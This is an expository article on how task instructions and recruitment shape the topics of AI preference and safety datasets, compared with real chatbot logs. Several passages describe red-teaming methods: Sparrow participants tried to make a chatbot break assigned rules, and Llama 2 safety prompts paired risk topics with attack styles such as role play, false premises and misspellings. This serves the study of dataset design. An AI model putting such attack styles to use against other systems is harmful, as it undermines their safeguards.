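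Participants given a specific rule were more likely to produce a violation of it than participants given the general rule. The difference was especially large for financial advice, which seldom seemed to occur to people with the general rule, even though it was on their list. Listing a topic as an example apparently has a much weaker effect than assigning it, so it is less likely that Anthropic's brief list of example topics was enough to steer its red-team workers towards neglected subjects.

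Violations are an imperfect measure of topics, since they also depend on the model's weaknesses. Financial advice violations indicate the topic fairly reliably, because a model can hardly give such advice in a conversation about something else, but a model could break the rule against threats on any subject.

The general rule also had the advantage of exposing harms that none of the specific rules covered. Glaese and colleagues found such harms in at least 19 of the 566 conversations that used it (3.4%). In five, the model gave advice on killing or poisoning people, and in three it gave advice on suicide. In another, it claimed that climbers on Mount Everest do not need breathing apparatus. The true number may be higher, because the researchers only checked 36 conversations that a simple filter had picked out.

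Specific rules also made harm easier to judge. Raters' agreement, measured on a scale like kappa's, was 0.53 on whether a conversation broke any specific rule and 0.37 on whether it broke the general rule. This is better evidence than the Anthropic figures on whether definitions help, because the same conversations were rated both ways. Definitions seem to help, though raters still disagreed often when using the specific rules.

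The rule-by-rule labels also helped in training. Glaese and colleagues trained two classifiers on the same conversations, one to predict violations of each rule separately and one to predict only whether a conversation was safe. The first scored 0.85 at detecting violations and the second 0.77, where guessing would score 0.5. More detailed labels can therefore improve a model without changing what people write about.

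Sparrow's preference data came from a separate task, so the assigned rules did not directly influence its topics. In that task, participants saw an unfinished conversation and chose how it should continue. A model wrote the user's messages as well as the chatbot's. DeepMind also limited how much data it would collect on sensitive topics and let people skip any rule that upset them.

Meta used a broader list for the safety data of its Llama 2 models. *Llama 2* (2023) describes instructions that combined a subject with a style of attack. The subjects fell into three groups:

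- illicit and criminal activities, such as terrorism, theft and human trafficking
- hateful and harmful activities, such as defamation, self-harm, eating disorders and discrimination
- unqualified advice on medical, financial or legal matters

The styles included false premises, misspellings, metaphors and role play. Separating style from topic lets a developer check whether, for example, all the prompts about theft use role play.

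Meta's list includes several subjects that were less common in Anthropic's red-team data, such as self-harm and human trafficking. It also has a separate category for professional advice, which the Sparrow result suggests is worthwhile. None of the examples for the three categories is a request for malicious code, the subject that Anthropic's workers missed. Such a request would fit under criminal activities, but annotators would have to think of it themselves.

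Meta's list of attack styles included non-English languages, so this part of the data could include prompts written in another language to trip up the model. If ordinary requests in that language were scarce elsewhere in training, a model might learn to treat the language itself as a sign of an attack. The instructions don't show that this happened.

Some projects fix the kind of task and leave the subject open. *IndoPref* (2025), an Indonesian preference dataset, used categories such as maths, logic, programming, creative writing and brainstorming, and native speakers wrote many of the prompts from scratch. The software company Databricks also used fixed task categories when its employees wrote the Dolly dataset.

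Categories like these guarantee that programming appears, even if few writers would have chosen it, but not that health, religion or money will. In *IndoPref*, the prompts' cultural relevance depends on the native speakers who wrote them, because a category called "logic" is the same in any country. The size of a category in such a dataset is a poor guide to what people want to ask about, since the designers chose the categories.

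### Recent datasets with detailed instructions

Instructions to the model can matter as much as instructions to workers. Meta's Community Alignment dataset contains 233,319 comparisons by people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) explain in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that the dataset's main innovation is how a model produces the answers people choose between.

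Developers normally sample answers independently, and the answers are often alike. Zhang and colleagues tested 21 models on everyday prompts and used another model to judge which values each answer expressed. On average, only 15% of sets of four answers included at least one that leaned towards traditional values. For "survival" values, which emphasise economic and physical security, the figure was 30%. When they instead asked a model to write four answers that "represent diverse values", the figures rose to 60% and 53%. The judging model was right 80–91% of the time on answers that people had labelled, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Errors of that size are unlikely to explain the increase for traditional values, though.

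Zhang and colleagues give the example of a person struggling with a loss. Some people would like a reply that affirms their faith, while others prefer secular advice. If a model produces only secular replies, no comparison can record the first group's preference. A dataset could therefore contain plenty of prompts about grief and still hold no information about religious comfort, because the replies are too similar.

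*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes another recent dataset, for which the annotator guidelines are all public. Sixteen people compared long research reports written by AI. They had to read both reports in full, pick one without declaring a tie, and give a reason in one to three sentences. Before they started, they had to agree with at least 80% of a set of reference choices. These rules explain how people judged reports on a given query, but reveal little about why the queries cover the topics they do.

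### How prompts pass from one dataset to another

Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024) took all the prompts for *PersonalLLM*, a benchmark for adapting AI models to individual tastes, from existing collections. They wanted open-ended prompts that people would like to see answered in different ways. They gathered 37,919 prompts, dropped any longer than 2,400 characters, and drew 10,402 of the rest at random.

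| Source of the prompts | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness data | 8,117 | 78% |
| Nvidia's HelpSteer | 1,290 | 12% |
| RewardBench, a set of tests for reward models | 995 | 10% |

Zollo and colleagues had eight newer models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, write new answers. They also replaced human judges with simulated users, built by combining the scores of ten reward models. Most of the topics still came from Anthropic's crowdworkers.

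PersonalLLM's mix of prompts differs somewhat from Anthropic's. It takes prompts from conversations with the base model and the RLHF models, but none from the rejection-sampling stage, which produced the largest share of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. About 41% of the reused prompts come from conversations with RLHF models, which supplied only 19% of those comparisons. If workers asked better models for more ambitious things, this selection would tilt the benchmark towards such requests.

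In PersonalLLM, simulated users disagreed more about answers to prompts with words such as "imagine", "opinion" or "poem" than about answers to prompts that began with "who", "when" or "where". A dataset full of factual questions would make people's tastes look more alike than they are. The amount of disagreement in PersonalLLM therefore depends partly on what Anthropic's workers asked when they could request any kind of help.

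Researchers sometimes reuse a dataset's instructions along with its prompts. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), which studied how people read answers before they choose, used 1,000 random examples from Anthropic's helpfulness data and adapted Anthropic's guidance on choosing. The study used the helpfulness part because pilot participants found its instructions more intuitive, so the wording of a task can affect which of its data is reused.

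The researchers also left out the longest tenth of the examples, to spare participants very long texts. Length limits can cut some kinds of request much more than others. Like the limit in PersonalLLM, this one probably removes many prompts in which a worker pasted in a document and asked for a summary, a task Anthropic had specifically encouraged.

The red-team prompts were reused too, in the safety dataset BeaverTails. Any gap in the original prompts, such as the lack of requests for harmful code, carries over to each later dataset unless somebody adds new prompts. Reuse can also mislead anyone who counts datasets to judge what people want to ask. Three datasets with many questions about cooking are much weaker evidence that people want to ask about cooking if all three took their questions from the same workers.

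### Why the projects are hard to compare

The projects differ in almost everything that could influence their topics:

| Project | Who wrote the prompts | What the writers had to do | Fixed categories | Published breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Contractors, then mostly customers | Contractors: invent a task, add examples to one, or follow an applicant's plans | None for plain prompts | Customer prompts by kind of task |
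| LaMDA, 2022 | Employees, volunteers and crowdworkers | Raise any topic, raise a sensitive one, or provoke an unsafe reply | Three kinds of conversation | Chatbot replies by kind of harm |
| Sparrow rule-breaking task, 2022 | Paid participants | Make the chatbot break one rule | 23 rules | Violations by rule |
| OpenAssistant, 2023 | Volunteers | Ask varied, realistic or challenging questions | None | 33 topics, without shares |
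| Llama 2 safety data, 2023 | Meta's annotators | Write prompts that could draw an unsafe reply | Three risk groups and several styles of attack | No shares in the guidelines |
| IndoPref, 2025 | Native speakers, for many of the prompts | Write original and culturally relevant prompts | Kinds of task | Model accuracy by category |

The entries in the last column are especially hard to compare. A list of tasks, a list of broken rules and a set of word clouds have no common unit, so readers cannot tell from them whether health, for instance, was more common in one project than in another. Researchers could partly solve this by running one classifier over the opening prompts of every public dataset, but they could not include LaMDA's conversations, which Google kept private.

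Even with comparable counts, the causes would be hard to separate. OpenAssistant's word clouds contain many programming terms, for at least two plausible reasons: the volunteers came largely from the machine learning community, and the guidelines asked for requests that needed specialised knowledge. To tell these apart, someone would have to give the same guidelines to different people, or different guidelines to the same people. The Sparrow comparison is informative because it changed the assignment and kept the model the same.

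Published instructions can also differ from what a particular worker saw. Ouyang and colleagues revised theirs throughout the InstructGPT project as they gave contractors feedback and found confusing passages. Kilcher and colleagues printed OpenAssistant's guidelines as they stood at the time of writing. Without dated versions of the instructions and dated prompts, nobody can check whether a change in the instructions changed the topics.

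Developers of leading models now disclose less than they did in 2022, when OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and Anthropic all published at least part of what they told the people who wrote their prompts. In 2026, Lambert described cutting-edge research in this field as often hidden within large technology companies. Meta's release of Community Alignment, a large and recent dataset, is a partial exception, but it does not show what data or instructions Meta uses for its own assistants.

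## How collected topics compare with what users ask

Developers can compare commissioned prompts, which people write at a developer's request, with records of real chatbot use. Ideally, one classifier would sort both by topic, but nobody seems to have published such a study. Researchers have used the same tools to analyze both for length, language and offensive content. They have also used one topic classifier on two records of real use, and the results differed widely.

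### Four records of real use

Two of the best-known records of what users ask come from free research websites. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a million conversations that visitors had with 25 models between April and August 2023. Zheng and colleagues clustered the prompts from 100,000 English conversations into 20 groups and had GPT-4 summarise each one. Most questions were about coding and software, which took up five of the groups. They warned that the result might not reflect real-world use. Two groups contained many messages written from the same template, which somebody may have submitted with a script.

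For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to anyone who let them publish the conversations. In a sample of 1,000 English conversations from the first edition, 61.9% were requests for help with writing, 13.6% for analysis or explanations of decisions and 6.3% for facts, while 6.7% were about coding and 6.1% involved maths. The newest edition has 4.8 million conversations and, according to *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), runs to July 2025.

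The other two records belong to companies, which publish summaries but not the conversations. For OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) had an AI model sort messages from consumer accounts into 24 topics. Practical guidance, which includes tutoring and health advice, made up 28.3% of messages, writing 28.1% and seeking information 21.3%. Programming accounted for only 4.2%, and relationships and personal reflection for 1.9%. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that the same three groups still led in 2026, but that images and other media had grown to 7.8% of messages after the company released a new image model in April.

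Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) sorts conversations in its chat and Cowork products by what they produce. Explanations accounted for 17% of conversations, documents or reports for 15%, and guidance for 11%. Code and other technical work made up about a sixth.

### Which shares can be compared

Coding makes up a sixth of Claude conversations in one report and more than twice that in another. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* gives 35% for February 2026, based on the tasks people brought to Claude. The lower figure, from June, describes outputs and excludes Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Neither figure is wrong, but a developer couldn't compare them to tell whether coding had declined.

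Analyses of the same conversations can differ widely on what users ask about. *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (2024) sorted 295,000 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M into 150 clusters and put 53,000 of them, or 18%, under coding. Zheng and colleagues had found that most of the questions were about coding, but they counted follow-up messages as well as opening ones and dropped very short and very long prompts. *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* also put machine learning and maths under "knowledge questions", its largest category.

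The results also depend on which model assigns the labels. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella reported in an earlier draft of their study of donated ChatGPT histories that the share of conversations in which people delegated a task rose from below 20% in early 2023 to 30–35% by late 2025. In the September 2026 version, after changing their labelling, they found that this share did not grow.

OpenAI's broad topic groups come closest to a common standard for comparing topic shares, since several outside projects, including *ShareChat*, have adopted them. But OpenAI counts messages, while most outside projects count conversations, so a long conversation weighs more in OpenAI's figures.

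### One classifier on two groups of users

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's draft contains the most useful direct comparison. They used GPT-4o to sort the ChatGPT histories of people they recruited through Clickworker into OpenAI's topics, then did the same with 398,050 WildChat conversations from 20 countries. The WildChat averages below are calculated from the gaps the draft reports for India and Brazil. The last column comes from OpenAI's 2025 study, which used a different model and counted messages.

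| Topic group | WildChat, average of 20 countries | Crowdworkers' own ChatGPT conversations | Consumer ChatGPT messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 20.0% | 28.8% | 28.3% |
| Seeking information | 10.2% | 22.0% | 21.3% |
| Writing | 32.3% | 21.5% | 28.1% |
| Technical help | 16.8% | 8.5% | 5.1% |

The gaps are larger within a single country. Programming made up 34.4% of Indian conversations in WildChat but 7.6% of those that Indian crowdworkers donated. In Brazil, the figures were 17.3% and 2.4%. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella attribute this to the kind of person who finds a research website and, in India, probably also to the country's many software engineers.

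Heavy users may also explain part of the difference, because the WildChat sample included only people with at least ten conversations. In the British part, 445 users supplied 43,936 conversations, about 99 each, and 40.2% were requests for fiction, compared with 18.5% in the American part. A few people writing very long novels could produce that gap.

The shares of the crowdworkers' own conversations devoted to practical guidance and to seeking information were each within one percentage point of the shares for ChatGPT users in general. This suggests that recruiting from a labour platform does not by itself lead to unusual topics. If crowdworkers write about different things when a developer pays them for prompts, the task is a more likely reason than the people. However, the evidence is indirect. These workers lived in different countries from Anthropic's workers, and similar totals for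 broad categories can hide differences within them.

### What commissioned prompts contain too much or too little of

Long documents are the clearest shortage in the collected data. Zheng et al. and Zhao et al. both measured prompts in tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes, using the same tokeniser. A turn is one user message and the reply to it.

| Dataset | Who wrote the prompts | Average tokens per prompt | Average turns |
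|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2022 data | Crowdworkers | 18.9 | 2.3 |
| OpenAssistant | Volunteers | 36.9 | 2.3 |
| Dolly | Databricks employees | 110.3 | 1.0 |
| Chatbot Arena | Website visitors | 52.3 | 1.2 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Website visitors | 69.5 | 2.0 |
| WildChat | Website visitors | 295.6 | 2.5 |

The average WildChat prompt is more than 15 times as long as the average prompt in Anthropic's data. A few enormous prompts raise the WildChat average, so the typical gap is probably much smaller. Prompts become that long when people paste in documents, which crowdworkers have little reason to do if they have no document of their own. Instructions can make collected prompts longer. Dolly's prompts are longer than those in LMSYS-Chat-1M, probably because some of its task categories, such as summarising, came with a passage of text.

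The number of follow-up requests depends mostly on the interface. Dolly has none because its format allowed only one exchange. Anthropic's data averages 2.3 turns per conversation, similar to the user logs, and this is probably an underestimate. Zheng and colleagues counted 338,704 "conversations" in it, about twice the number of comparisons, so they apparently counted the chosen and rejected versions separately. Each comparison also includes the conversation up to that point, so a four-turn conversation appears several times at shorter lengths, which lowers the average.

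Follow-ups in commissioned data may still differ from those of real users. Zhao and colleagues noticed that real users often leave out what they want at first and need another exchange to get it, and that they also change subject midway. Crowdworkers continue because the task requires it, and nobody has counted how many of their follow-ups correct a misunderstanding or ask for a revision.

Personal advice is probably scarce in commissioned data too, though there is less evidence for this. More than a quarter of consumer ChatGPT messages ask for practical guidance, and Anthropic found that more than 80% of the Claude conversations that produced guidance were for personal purposes. No commissioned dataset has a published figure to compare with these. Participants in DeepMind's Sparrow study seldom thought of financial advice unless someone assigned it, which is consistent with a shortage. Workers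 can make up questions about a rash or a debt, but they will leave out details that someone with that problem would include.

The amount of coding varies between datasets. Anthropic's red-team workers wrote no requests for harmful code, whereas OpenAssistant's volunteers wrote a great deal about programming. The right amount depends on the product, since a dataset with 15% coding would have too much for consumer ChatGPT and too little for Claude.

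The difference is sharper for sexual content. Zhao and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags potentially harmful text, over several datasets. It flagged 6.05% of user messages in WildChat and 3.08% in a sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M, compared with 0.53% in OpenAssistant and almost none in Dolly. About 89% of the flagged WildChat messages were sexual. OpenAssistant's low figure is unsurprising, since its rules discouraged sexual requests.

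Red-team tasks only partly fill this gap. In Anthropic's red-team data, reviewers most often found discrimination and hate speech. Of the LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations that the moderation tool flagged, 62% contained sexual content and only 7% contained hate. The two projects use different categories, but the contrast suggests that people told to provoke a model write many more insults than people who want something harmful from it.

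Zhao and colleagues also tested how well each dataset covered the others by training copies of a small Llama 2 model on each dataset's opening prompts and measuring how well each copy predicted the prompts in the other datasets. The copy trained on WildChat predicted OpenAssistant's prompts better than any other except the one trained on OpenAssistant itself. Commissioned prompts may therefore be a narrower selection of what users ask. However, WildChat's size could have helped the copy trained on it, and the results depend on style and wording as well as subject.

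### Chatbot Arena and the limits of logs

Chatbot Arena, the voting website that later became LMArena, is an example of how a website can influence prompts without giving instructions. In 2023, visitors could talk to one model, two anonymous models chosen at random, or two models of their choice, for free and without registering. To keep people coming back, Zheng and colleagues made the comparison into a game and regularly published model rankings.

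These visitors chose their own topics, but their task on the page was to judge two models. A good question for judging models is short, easy to check and hard for a weak model, and the visitor needn't want to know the answer. This would explain why the "strawberry" question came up so often on LMArena in 2025. It would also fit the average of 1.2 turns, since a person who is only testing the models can vote after one answer and leave.

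LMArena attracts people who care which model is best, and many of them work with software. About 30% of its prompts in 2025 were about programming and AI development, compared with 4.2% of consumer ChatGPT messages. Different category labels may explain some of that gap, but probably not all of it.

The choice of models also affects the prompts. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, the moderation tool flagged something the user wrote in 3% of conversations with Vicuna-13B, an open model, and in 23% of those with the larger Vicuna-33B. Users may have sought out a model that would comply, or a small group may have raised the rate by sending the same prompts many times, since Zheng and colleagues did not remove duplicates.

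WildChat has different biases. Its makers hosted the chatbot on Hugging Face, a site for AI developers, and links to it circulated on Reddit. They think its anonymity attracted people who wanted to write things they would avoid on a site that required an account. *WildVis* (2024), a tool for exploring chat logs, shows a cluster of requests for image-generator prompts in WildChat and a cluster of chemistry conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M. The two sites collected noticeably different material even though both were free and open to anyone.

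Company logs avoid the peculiarities of research sites, but each covers only that company's customers and products. *Signals individual data* (2026) runs to September 2026 and omits business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, so OpenAI says the figures probably underrepresent business and technical use. When programmers move from chat to a coding tool, coding falls in the chat logs even if they are asking for more of it overall.

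The product can also change how people ask for the same thing. In Anthropic's June report, the median Claude chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt. A developer deciding how many follow-up requests to collect would arrive at very different numbers depending on which data they used.

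The topics users ask about also vary with timing. Personal use made up about 35% of Claude conversations on weekdays and just under half at weekends. Tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April as on an average day in May. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) used data from a single week in February, which would not have included that peak.

### Which distribution to aim for

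Some researchers want the topics in training data to match what users ask about. *The Shifted and The Overlooked* (2023) compared conversations shared by ChatGPT users with the standard tests in language research, found a clear gap, and argued that the field should shift towards what people ask. The paper was about research priorities rather than preference data, but its reasoning applies to both. If each topic's share of the training data equals its share of use, training reduces the average error that users would encounter.

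This makes most sense if every mistake matters equally, which is where the case for oversampling begins. Let $u_t$ be the share of use on subject $t$, $c_t$ the cost of a bad answer there and $L_t$ the model's error. The quantity to reduce is then

$$\sum_t u_t\, c_t\, L_t ,$$

so each subject should be weighted by its use multiplied by its cost. Suppose that one prompt in 1,000 concerns self-harm and that a bad answer to it is 100 times as costly as an ordinary one. Self-harm should then have about 9% of the weight, not 0.1%. Matching use is the special case in which all the costs are equal.

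Preferences on rare subjects are also harder to estimate because the samples are small. The moderation tool flagged self-harm in 863 of the million conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M. A dataset of 100,000 comparisons with the same mix would include about 86 on self-harm, and an estimate of what people prefer on that subject would have a margin of error of roughly 11 percentage points. For contested subjects, a developer may want to know whether people in five countries disagree. Dividing 86 comparisons evenly would leave about 17 per country, with a margin of around 24 points, too wide to detect most disagreements.

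Zheng and colleagues used this kind of oversampling to train a model to detect harmful messages. They combined 1,000 flagged messages from each of five categories with only 1,000 ordinary ones, and added 3,000 other conversations for variety. On a test made up mostly of harmful messages that OpenAI's tool had missed, the model's score rose from 0.35 to 0.65, where 1 is perfect. They didn't train a second model on the natural mix, so the result shows that oversampling can work but not how much it helped.

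People who favour matching topics to use can reply that somebody has to decide how much errors on each topic matter, and that a developer's guesses may be worse than a count of what people ask. But use isn't an independent standard either, because people ask for what they think a model can do. Media requests grew after OpenAI released a better image model, and OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that within six months of signing up, users double the number of distinct tasks they have tried. A developer who copied the mix of topics in last year's logs would undersample the kinds of requests people are only now learning to make.

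Developers can collect extra data on rare subjects and still control how much those subjects influence training by labelling the data by subject and adjusting its weight. If self-harm makes up 5% of the comparisons and the developer wants it to have 1% of the weight, each of those comparisons should count about a fifth as much as other comparisons. Collecting only a handful of comparisons and giving them a huge weight works badly because it also magnifies their errors.

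The source of the extra prompts matters as much as their number. Zheng and colleagues oversampled messages that people had sent for their own reasons. A developer who instead asks crowdworkers to write about self-harm will get the crowdworkers' guesses about what a person in distress would type. The difference between red-team insults and the requests on free websites suggests that such guesses can be very inaccurate. But real messages on these subjects are among the most private that people send, so developers may have to commission some of them.

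## An experiment with three invitations, and the effect of participants' backgrounds

Most datasets come with one set of instructions, so nobody can tell what the same people would have written under another. PRISM, whose data is public, instead gave each participant three invitations to write to chatbots: about anything, about something tied to their values, and about something controversial. It also recorded each person's age, gender, ethnicity, religion and country of birth, so researchers can compare the effect of the wording with the effect of participants' backgrounds.

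### How PRISM worked

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 fluent English speakers through Prolific, which pays people to take part in online studies. The participants were born in 75 countries, but 42% came from the United States or the United Kingdom, where the researchers wanted samples that roughly matched the census. Everyone first filled in a survey about themselves. Then 1,396 of them, paid £9 an hour, held 8,011 conversations with 21 models between 22 November and 22 December 2023.

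The researchers asked each person for six conversations, two under each of three invitations:

- the open invitation: "Ask, request or talk to the model about anything. It is up to you!"
- the values invitation, which asked for "something important to you or that represents your values" and suggested work, religion, family and relationships, politics or culture
- the controversy invitation, which asked for "something controversial or where people would disagree in your community, culture or country"

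Each participant picked an invitation and then typed an opening prompt. Up to four models answered, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each rating as a number from 1 to 100. The model with the highest rating then continued the conversation.

### Finding the topics

Kirk and colleagues analysed only the opening prompts, because model replies could not yet have influenced them. They turned each prompt into an embedding of 768 numbers, compressed it to 20, and ran a clustering algorithm that leaves out prompts that don't fit any group. This produced 22 topics. GPT-4 Turbo suggested a name for each, and the researchers checked the names.

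The algorithm assigned about 30% of the prompts to no topic. The published shares are therefore probably too low, since some of those prompts may well concern cooking or religion. The researchers also required a topic to have at least 80 prompts, about 1% of the total, so a rarer subject couldn't appear in the results even if all its prompts came from one invitation. Job search had 448 prompts (5.6%), religion 441, recipes 360 and abortion 158. Some prompts are only loosely related to their topic, such as a question about the benefits of vitamin E in the recipe topic and one about when Blackpool turns on its Christmas lights in the weather topic.

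The leftovers also include two prompts that somebody apparently pasted from the instructions into the chat box. One reads "talk to the model about something important", and the other is a similar fragment of the controversy invitation.

### Comparing groups

To see whether a group wrote about a topic more than its size would predict, Kirk and colleagues calculated an over-representation factor. Write $N_{g,t}$ for the number of prompts on topic $t$ from group $g$, $N_t$ for all prompts on that topic, and $b_g$ for the group's share of participants. The factor is

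$$F_{g,t} = \frac{N_{g,t}/N_t}{b_g}.$$

A factor of 1 means the group wrote its expected share. Women, for example, wrote 168 of the 286 prompts about gender and LGBTQ+ identity, or 58.7%. They made up 47.9% of participants, so their factor is 58.7 / 47.9 = 1.23.

The factor is unstable for small groups. Non-binary people wrote 14 of the same 286 prompts (4.9%) and made up 1.4% of participants, which gives a factor of 3.5. If they had written five fewer, the factor would have been about 2.3. The factor is also calculated for one characteristic at a time. If older participants were more often religious, for instance, it could not separate the effect of age from that of religion.

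For that, the researchers ran a regression for each topic:

$$y_{i,c} = \alpha + \beta_1'\,\text{gender}_i + \beta_2'\,\text{age}_i + \beta_3'\,\text{region}_i + \beta_4'\,\text{ethnicity}_i + \beta_5'\,\text{religion}_i + \beta_6'\,\text{invitation}_{i,c} + \varepsilon_{i,c}$$

Here $y_{i,c}$ is 1 if participant $i$ wrote about the topic in conversation $c$ and 0 if not. Each coefficient is a difference in probability from a reference category: men, people aged 18 to 24, people born in the United States, White people, the non-religious, and the open invitation. If 1% of a group's open prompts are about abortion and the coefficient for the controversy invitation is 0.05, the regression predicts that 6% of its controversy prompts will be.

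### What each invitation produced

The invitation had a clear effect. Of its 44 coefficients, two for each of the 22 topics, 37 were statistically significant at the 99% level. Climate change was the only topic with no significant link to the invitation.

| Invitation | Topics that Kirk and colleagues linked to it |
|---|---|
| Open | Popular culture, recipes and cooking, travel |
| Values | Managing relationships, job search, religion and spirituality |
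| Controversy | Gender and LGBTQ+ identity, the Israel–Palestine conflict, abortion |

The values invitation itself mentioned work, religion, and family and relationships, which are also the topics in its row. Participants may have chosen these topics because they care most about them, or because the invitation listed them. Politics was on the list too, but the researchers don't single it out for this invitation, perhaps because political subjects also fitted the controversy invitation. Dropping the list for some participants, or giving them a different one, would show whether it influenced their choices.

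The controversy invitation is better evidence that wording can influence which topics people raise without naming them. It mentions no subject, so participants came up with abortion and gender themselves. Their choices also depended on the date. The collection began about six weeks after Hamas's attack on Israel in October 2023, and 320 prompts (4.0%) were about the conflict. The same invitation would probably produce different topics today.

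One weakness of the design is that participants chose the order of their conversations and selected the invitation before each one. Someone who already wanted to ask about abortion would have picked the "controversial" invitation for that question, so the invitation would only have sorted a topic that was going to come up anyway. This sorting could exaggerate the differences between the three sets of prompts. It can't fully explain them, because the quota required everyone to write two conversations about something controversial and two about something important to them, whether or not they had come with such questions. Randomly assigning each person one invitation would have avoided the problem.

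The open conversations are also an imperfect baseline. Participants had just described their core beliefs and guiding principles in the survey, which could have made them more likely to talk about values. But they also knew they had other slots for serious subjects, so they may have used the open ones for lighter subjects such as recipes. PRISM's design gives no way to measure either effect.

Comparisons with other datasets suggest that the invitations changed the overall mix of topics, not only how people sorted their questions. Kirk and colleagues found that "populist", "multicultural" and "Waitangi" (where Māori chiefs and the British Crown signed New Zealand's founding treaty) appeared in PRISM but not in Anthropic's helpfulness data or OpenAssistant. OpenAssistant's distinctive words were mostly about software. Recruitment explains part of the difference, since PRISM had dozens of participants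 from New Zealand.

Asking participants to discuss controversial topics produced little of the sexual content that is common in user logs. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 1.7% of participants' messages in PRISM, compared with 6.05% in WildChat. Across everything PRISM's participants wrote, including survey answers, the tool flagged 387 texts for harassment and 21 for sexual content. Anthropic's red-team data showed a similar pattern.

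### What participants' backgrounds added

Background mattered as well, but less consistently. After accounting for the invitation, 73 of the 638 coefficients for gender, age, region, ethnicity and religion were significant at the 99% level, or 11%. Chance alone would produce about six. The clearest differences were these:

- Women and non-binary people wrote about gender and LGBTQ+ identity more than men did.
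- People aged 55 and over asked more about elections and travel than those aged 18 to 24, and less about relationships and finding work.
- Black participants wrote about climate change less than White participants.
- People from almost every other region asked about abortion less than Americans did.

Whether a coefficient is significant depends on the size of the groups as well as the size of the effect. Each invitation covered about a third of the conversations, while several of the demographic groups had only a few dozen members, so a real difference between small groups could easily go undetected. The 565 coefficients that were not significant are therefore a mixture of true nulls and real differences that PRISM was too small to detect. For the same reason, comparing the 11% with the 84% for the invitation does not show that wording matters about eight times as much as background.

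Some of the significant results are also hard to attribute. Participants from the Middle East were much more likely to write about the Israel–Palestine conflict, but there were only 50 of them, 94% were from Israel and 57% described themselves as Jewish. The effects of nationality, religion and region can't be separated in a group like that.

The regressions leave most of the variation in topics unexplained. Their average $R^2$, the share of variation a regression explains, is 0.03, and the highest is 0.11, for relationships. However, $R^2$ is low for any rare topic, even one that depends heavily on the invitation, so these values don't show that wording and background matter little. Suppose a topic makes up 6% of the controversy prompts and never appears under the other two invitations. The invitation completely determines whether the topic can come up, yet $R^2$ would be only 0.04, because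 the other 94% of controversy prompts are about something else.

A separate analysis by Kirk and colleagues gives a better sense of how much different people's prompts overlap. They looked for sets of opening prompts that meant almost the same thing and came from more than one person. They found 273 sets, which averaged just under four prompts each and together made up about 13% of all prompts. In 84% of the sets, the writers were no more alike than randomly drawn participants. For instance, fourteen people asked whether God exists, and half of them were religious. The exceptions included questions about gun laws, which came mostly from White Americans, and questions about Scottish independence and Brexit, which came mostly from White Britons.

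So a developer who recruits a more varied crowd should expect some new subjects, particularly national ones, and many of the same questions from different people. The new subjects will also be limited to what people raise in English. Nearly 99% of the text in PRISM is in English. Prolific's members are also not typical of their countries, and all of its eligible workers in Africa lived in South Africa.

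### Class, language and a reused invitation

PRISM's regressions didn't include social class, although the survey recorded education and employment. Bassignana, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2025) studied class in *The AI Gap*, asking 1,000 Prolific members in the United Kingdom and the United States to place themselves on a ten-step social ladder and to copy in the last ten requests they had sent to a chatbot. They collected 6,482 prompts that people had written for their own purposes, without instructions about topic.

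People near the top of the ladder more often used chatbots for writing, coding, maths and data analysis, while those near the bottom used them more for brainstorming, general knowledge and casual conversation. Travel and inclusivity came up more among those at the top. Prompts also got shorter as status rose, from an average of 27.0 words in the lowest group to 18.4 in the highest.

The link between class and tasks seems weak, although Bassignana and colleagues call it strong. Their chi-squared value of 88.4 on 4,809 answers corresponds to a Cramér's V of about 0.1 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (a perfect one), which is usually considered weak. In a sample this large, an association of that size is very unlikely to be pure chance, though the test treats several answers from one person as independent. They also found no significant difference between classes in the variety of vocabulary.

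These differences are in the topics people raise with a chatbot unprompted. A narrow instruction might eliminate them, since a worker told to ask about criminal activity can't ask for a travel itinerary. An open instruction leaves more room for them, so it matters more whom the developer recruits.

Participants' backgrounds can also affect the topics through language. *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (2024) describes the Aya red-teaming dataset, for which the organisers paid native speakers of eight languages, including Hindi, Arabic, Serbian and Filipino, to write prompts. It explains that the usual shortcut, writing prompts in English and translating them, carries over the concerns of English speakers. Aya's annotators also labelled each harm "global" if people everywhere would recognise it, or "local" if recognising it requires knowledge of a particular culture or history. With these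 labels, researchers can separate subjects that a translated English dataset could cover from those that need local writers. The labels may also act as instructions, because annotators who know a category exists are more likely to think of harms that fit it.

Meta's Community Alignment dataset, which had 3,603 contributors from five countries, reused PRISM's values invitation almost word for word, including the list of work, religion, family, relationships, politics and culture. If religion and work turn out to be common topics in both datasets, that won't be independent evidence that people everywhere care about them most.

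Community Alignment combined prompts written by people with 1,146 opening prompts written by a language model. Zhang and colleagues told the model to avoid politics, physical and mental health, hate speech and civil rights, among other subjects. The invitation to contributors suggested politics as a topic, so the two parts of the dataset came from nearly opposite instructions. Contributors also worked through the model's prompts before writing their own. These were everyday requests for recommendations and writing help, and some contributors may have taken them as examples of what to ask.

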